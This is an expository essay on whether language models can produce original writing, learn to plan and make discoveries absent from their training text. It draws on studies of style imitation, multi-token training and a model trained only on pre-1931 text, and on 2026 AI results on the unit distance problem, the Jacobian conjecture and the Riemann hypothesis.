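More training on finished text can remove some of the dullness. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers with graduate training in creative writing compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each wrote up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, from a detailed description of the content. Readers chose between a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The expert readers were 28 of these writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people.

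When the models had only instructions and examples in their prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human excerpts for both style and quality. The researchers then trained a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The experts now chose the AI's excerpt about 74% of the time for matching the author's style and 58% of the time for quality. General readers chose it 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality. A program for detecting AI text identified 97% of the excerpts from the prompted models but only 3% of those from the models trained on an author's works.

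The novels contained no drafts or notes, so a record of how an author worked doesn't seem necessary for imitating that author's style over a page. Clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of the prompted excerpts, but this effect disappeared after the extra training. The lack of recorded process is therefore an unlikely cause of the clichés. The amount of an author's work made little difference within the range tested.

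However, the task left out much of what an author does. The prompts specified the content, a 450-word excerpt doesn't need a plot that holds together over a whole book, and imitating a known author is different from developing one's own style. ChatGPT had also been through post-training, so it had not learned from finished text alone.

The experts seem to have found the results unsettling. In interviews for a related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), writers said that learning they had preferred AI writing made them doubt their taste and question what counts as good writing.

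### Answers that depend on an unwritten plan

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever made it up probably thought of "sneakers" first and then noticed that the word connects shoes with spies. The answer comes last in the joke, so a model that writes from left to right has to choose it before writing the question.

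Nagarajan and colleagues built small artificial tasks with this structure, so that they could check every output against the training data. In the first, each "parent" has a set of "children", and the training examples list two children followed by their shared parent, as in "shoes, spies, sneakers". The model never sees the full list of relationships. After training, it has to produce new examples of the same kind. The researchers score it as follows:

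score = different outputs that are both valid and new / all outputs

Suppose a model produces 100 examples. If 50 are copies from the training data, 10 are invalid, and the other 40 include 15 repeats, it scores 0.25.

The simplest method is to pick a parent and then two of its children, but next-token prediction makes this hard to learn. When the model predicts the parent, both children are already in the training text, so it only needs to find the parent they share. Once it can do this, predicting the last word no longer trains it to choose the parent in advance. It then has to learn which children can follow each other. With 10 parents that have 100 children each, there are 1,000 parent-child links but 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so a model that learns the pairs separately needs far more examples than one that learns the links.

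In the second task, the model has to name three points that are all connected to each other in a network it has learned. The other two tasks involve lists of connections that can be reordered to form a circle or a line. For example, 3–1, 4–2, 1–4 and 2–3 form the circle 3–1–4–2–3. A list counts as new only if its arrangement is new, not just its numbers. In the first task, starting with the parent would remove the need to plan. The other three tasks have no such order, because every part depends on the rest.

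The researchers compared ordinary training with a method that also makes the model predict all the tokens of an example at once. The model sees none of those tokens beforehand, so it can't use the two children to work out the parent. Gemma, a Google model with two billion weights, scored nearly five times as high with this method on the first two tasks and did better on the other two. The models trained only to predict the next token failed mainly by repeating their training examples.

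Much smaller standard networks gained little or nothing from predicting several tokens at once. A small diffusion model, which fills in a whole sequence over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, did up to five times better than next-token training. Tests on summarising news articles showed only a slight gain in variety for larger models, and not in every case.

Both training methods used the same finished examples, which included no record of the plan. The difference in scores therefore came from the training objective, not from missing data. This is good evidence that a model can learn to plan without text that describes planning. It also shows that a model may fail to infer a plan even when the examples contain enough information to infer it.

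Despite this result, next-token prediction may still be able to teach planning. Nagarajan and colleagues say the problem is that it needs too much data, and they expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. This fits the evidence that some large models choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Real stories also need much longer plans than three-word examples, and even the better methods were far from producing all the possible answers in some tasks.

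The same study tested another way of introducing chance. Normally a program draws each token at random, so a model may have to keep several possible plans open as it writes. The researchers put a meaningless string of random characters before each training example, then gave the model a new string before each output. Even when the program always took the most probable next token, the outputs varied and many were original. For Gemma, ordinary random draws without these strings produced almost nothing original. Perhaps the string lets the model settle on a single idea at the start, but the researchers say they don't fully understand the effect, and they haven't shown that it works for ordinary writing.

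They did not test reinforcement learning or written reasoning, and they doubt that writing out thoughts is an efficient way to find varied ideas, because a model might have to try an enormous number of them. The evidence from science is more encouraging. Evans (2026) found in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that reasoning models proposed a wider range of research ideas than other models.

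## Can models discover what their training text did not contain?

A discovery has to be new and turn out to be right, so a wide range of research ideas doesn't count as one. Two kinds of evidence bear on whether language models can make discoveries. Some researchers train models only on old texts, so that later discoveries can serve as a test. And in 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

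### Forecasts about new concepts

Benson-Tilsen, who argued that text leaves out too much of people's thinking, said in an online discussion of his forecasts that he would expect powerful AI much sooner if a model made new concepts of "comparable quality at a comparable rate to a human scientist". Another participant inferred a more specific prediction from his argument, that for three years no language model would produce a new concept that caught on in an existing field, for example one that more than a tenth of the people in the field used. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, but allowed for marginal cases in which a model helped a little.

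A single new definition wouldn't impress him. He pointed out that a short program could define new kinds of topological space by pairing up properties and requiring every subset with the first property to have the second. With a list of 100 properties, it would print 9,900 definitions, and a few would probably be new and useful, but the hard part is noticing which ones. He said he would be impressed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature.

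Benson-Tilsen also proposed removing everything related to angular momentum from a model's training text, while leaving in momentum and rotation. For an object moving in a circle, angular momentum is its mass times its speed times its distance from the centre. It stays the same unless something twists the object, which is why a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. He would be surprised and impressed if a model trained on this text could answer questions about angular momentum correctly, given some examples and time to think.

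Benson-Tilsen later lost confidence in this test. Someone predicted that a reasoning model trained this way would notice the same quantity appearing in several problems and learn to use it. He replied that he wouldn't be very surprised, and called his own example "underspecified/confused". He had found from the history that physicists worked on angular momentum in detail well before anyone developed the cross product, which modern textbooks use to define it. He was no longer sure whether the experimenters should delete the cross product too.

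Kepler's second law causes the same difficulty. It states that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which is the conservation of angular momentum in geometric form. If the experimenters leave it in, the training text already contains much of the concept. Removing it and everything like it may take out so much mechanics that the model's failure would be unsurprising.

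Benson-Tilsen also changed his forecast slightly. He came to think that models might show some weak or partial ability to form originary concepts, meaning ones they work out for themselves, and that a few of these might be new to everyone. He would still be surprised if AI systems produced many concepts that people found as interesting and useful as human ones. The revised forecast is harder to refute, because one striking concept from a model would no longer be strong evidence against it.

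### A model whose text stops in 1930

Researchers can train a model only on text from before people had an idea, instead of removing that idea from modern text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a vintage model in *Introducing talkie*. Talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

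In one test, they examined whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program one. They put a few Python functions in the prompt, then gave the model short programming tasks from HumanEval. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, which include code, but the vintage models improved slowly with size.

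All their correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". The model had to write the function that decodes the encoded word. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copied the example and occasionally altered a symbol could also succeed once in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model made this change compared with useless changes.

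They also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more surprising, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, after which the surprise levelled off. Levine and colleagues suggest testing vintage models on later inventions too, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

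Any such test has to deal with leakage, in which later knowledge gets into the training text, for example because a document has the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronisms, but it missed some. An earlier, seven-billion-weight version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leakage is a serious problem for a test of discovery because a model could seem to discover something that it had learned from a single stray footnote.

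Modern ideas can also enter during post-training. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its responses to invented requests, and trained talkie towards the better ones. Its average mark for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers acknowledge that this process gives talkie some modern habits, and the smaller version wrote in listicles afterwards. The base model, which had none of this training, is therefore better for studying what a model can learn from the text of 1930.

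### Could a model have found general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would try to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

How much a model would have to discover to reach general relativity depends on its cut-off date. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that, within a small region, gravity has the same effects as acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. A model with a 1911 cut-off could draw on all of this, though combining it into general relativity would still be an extraordinary achievement. A model like Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, which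 was trained only on text written before 1900, would have to discover special relativity as well. Big ideas develop over decades, as Benson-Tilsen found with angular momentum, so no cut-off date cleanly separates the text before an idea from the text after it.

If a model passed this test and the experimenters could rule out leakage, the result would be very strong evidence that a learner can discover things its training text did not contain. Failure by a model like talkie would be weak evidence of the opposite, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity.

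Talkie is also small, and its training text is poor. Olmo 3's initial training used almost 23 times as many tokens as Talkie's. Old books have to be scanned, and the scans are full of errors. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only about 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple corrections raised this to about 70%.

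To see how much the age of the text matters, the researchers trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Talkie scored lower on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did about equally well at basic language and arithmetic. Nobody would expect the twin to come up with a new theory of physics, so if talkie can't either, the age of its training text need not be the reason.

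Larger vintage models will help, but the amount of surviving historical text limits how capable they can become. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Claude Opus 5 learned from more than ten trillion tokens of text, and the systems that made discoveries in 2026 had also been trained on problems where their attempts were scored. A model trained on text up to 1911 would have even less to learn from than one trained on text up to 1930.

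### Points one unit apart

Researchers can use unsolved mathematical problems to test whether the strongest models can make discoveries. The training text can't contain a solution that nobody has found, although it can contain most of the ideas needed for one.

One such problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane. A 10-by-10 grid with a spacing of one unit has 180 such pairs. Paul Erdős knew of arrangements that give more pairs than a grid like this when there are many points, but in 1946 he conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reports that many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result in mathematics up to then.

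Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a guide to a collection of open problems, cites the unit distance result as an example of AI systems making "significant autonomous contributions" to mathematics. People chose the problem and checked the answer. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the result illustrates how well models can combine ideas from different areas of mathematics in a new way.

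Within a week, human researchers had adapted the central technique of the model's disproof to disprove another major conjecture. That is more impressive than the disproof alone because it shows that people could reuse part of the model's argument. Such reuse comes close to what Benson-Tilsen asks of a new concept, although he may not count a technique built from existing concepts.

### A counterexample anyone can check

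The next famous problem to be resolved was the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. The three-variable version concerns maps that turn three numbers x, y and z into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed near any point. The conjecture was that the whole map can then be reversed, so that no two points end up in the same place.

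In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map on social media that turns x, y and z into:

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A page of algebra shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet these three points all end up at (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

For the second point, 1 + xy is −1/2, so a is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other values are just as easy to check. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and adding variables that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension.

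In his post, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, Alpöge thanked his friend Akhil Mathew, a University of Chicago mathematician, for asking about the conjecture. He also thanked Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, "for working during the world cup final". Mathematicians could be certain of the answer, but they knew almost nothing about how the model had reached it, because Alpöge had not published his prompts or the model's output when Monash Lens covered the result.

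The mathematician Andrew Blumberg calls the result "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do" in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. A problem like this suits a machine because it can test a guess immediately, though it can't test every guess. The first formula has degree seven, and three formulas of that degree in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² possibilities. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

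The formulas also contain an idea that isn't obvious from looking at them. Let v = (1 + xy)(2 − 3xy − x²z). Some algebra then gives:

v³ − 2v² + bcv − 2ac² = 0

Given a, b and c, with c not zero, this is a cubic equation for v. It usually has three solutions, each leading back to a different starting point, so the map can't be reversed. A reader can work this out from the finished formulas, but that doesn't mean Fable found them this way.

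### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. One version uses the total obtained by adding the natural logarithm of p for every power of a prime p up to some number X. For X = 10, the powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is about 7.83. In this version, the hypothesis is that the total never differs from X by more than a constant times √X (log X)².

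On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community verified it the next day.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of a collaboration that built on older mathematics. A similar hypothesis, for systems in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers, had been proved decades earlier. One of its proofs uses Sergei Stepanov's method. To show that an equation has few solutions, you construct a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, just as (x − 3)⁵ is zero five times over at 3. If the polynomial has degree 100 and is zero five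 times over at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

This number of times is called the multiplicity, and mathematicians usually detect it by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so Stepanov's method had no obvious equivalent for them. The new proof imitates multiplicity with theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Applying several lifts in a row has an effect like raising the multiplicity. For the running total up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a total up to a million would need 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

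Alpöge writes that he had himself and Claude working on a combination of two ideas from a simpler problem, and that he found the setting in which to try it on the primes. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October, with a related result that OpenAI had announced, and ends on 16 November. He had prepared for this problem since he was a student, but he wrote that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof used.

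Claude did not work alone, as Alpöge chose the problem and much of the approach. But Claude's part seems not to have been routine, since a specialist who had studied the problem for years found it astonishing. Benson-Tilsen had said that one sign of the understanding he cared about was an analogy that carries much of the original's structure into a new domain. Using chains of theta lifts in place of multiplicity looks like such an analogy, although Alpöge and Claude seem to have developed it together.

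The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that the result is a proof, arguing that people must be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it. Nobody can read the 17 million lines of the first version, but a version with only 76,000 lines appeared within five days. Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow. The philosophers' objection is about what people gain from the proof, and it doesn't change the fact that a model helped to find a new mathematical truth.

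### New ideas or new combinations?

Famous successes can mislead if AI systems solve only the problems that happen to suit them. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reply that this explanation for the successes no longer works, because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. When someone asked Claude itself about the chance of success within 40 days, it estimated 0.05%.

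Counts of solved problems help address the same worry. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, mostly during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026) sorted AI's mathematical results into two kinds: counterexamples, and new applications of existing techniques that experts had not known about or thought of using. Counterexamples are the smaller group. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published results on 372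 open problems on 6 October, of which 78, or 21%, were counterexamples.

But a general proof can also consist of known techniques, so these figures don't show how many new concepts the models have produced. *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, an essay from July 2026, similarly distinguishes solving problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, which leading models do extremely well, from making new general concepts that are worth having for their own sake. OpenAI's Noam Brown made a similar point in August, saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

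The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more generous about the results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he refers to the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers from October and expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with them once they understand them. If he is right, nobody yet knows how many useful concepts the papers contain. Counting them will take longer than counting solved problems, because a concept's usefulness becomes clear when other people use it. Other people have used the unit distance technique once so far. Benson-Tilsen's remaining forecast, that AI systems won't produce large numbers of such concepts, is still open.

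The distinction between a new concept and a new combination is also less clear than these writers suggest. Someone who already had the ideas of mass, speed and distance from a centre only needed to multiply them to get angular momentum. It is a great concept because, of all the products they could have tried, this one stays constant and explains so much. One participant in the discussion with Benson-Tilsen argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very clever people have better building blocks and search more efficiently for useful combinations. On that view, we can't dismiss a model's proof as "only" a new combination without knowing how hard the combination was to find.

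### What the discoveries owe to text

These results show that a system that began by learning from human text can make a major discovery. Its training text had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and very little of it recorded how people discover such proofs. If the results were already "in the data" because all their ingredients were, as a sceptic could argue, the same would be true of most human mathematics.

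Discoveries by the leading models do not show that predicting text is enough, because these models also learn from scored attempts, a method that suits mathematics especially well. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The comparison is also apt because AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against itself. Move 37 was therefore good evidence of what the two kinds of training could do together, but not of what copying human games could do alone.

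The models also did much work that does not appear in the finished proofs. Leech and colleagues report that each of OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which they estimate very roughly at one to 20 million tokens. Twenty million tokens is about 15 million words, or more than a hundred long novels. The model got results on only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. This looks much more like searching and discarding than reciting a proof from start to finish. It fits Newman's 2023 argument that models would need training on the process of building and refining solutions, though reinforcement learning supplied that training without any record of how people do it.

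Most of this search is hidden from readers. OpenAI gave the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Collas makes a similar complaint about AI mathematics in general. He calls theorems, proofs and refutations the "residue" of mathematical work, and says its real product is human understanding. A future model trained on the October papers would again learn mostly from finished text, in this case written by a machine.

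People's contributions have varied between results. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found the arguments for ten problems the company announced in August, that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model then translated them into a form a computer could check. The tokens to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People contributed the problems and some of the writing in these cases, while work on the Riemann hypothesis also required a specialist's sense of where to look.

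Researchers could test how much of this comes from text alone by giving the base models the same open problems, with the same number of tokens and the same automatic checking. To separate the causes further, they could take a vintage base model, trained on mathematics from before 1931, give it reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, and see whether it proved theorems that people first proved later. If it did, and no later work had leaked into its training data, it would have done so without modern mathematics or any better record of human thinking than old books and journals provide. Talkie is probably too small for this, but the experiment doesn't need a model that could discover general relativity, because mathematicians have proved plenty of easier theorems since 1930.
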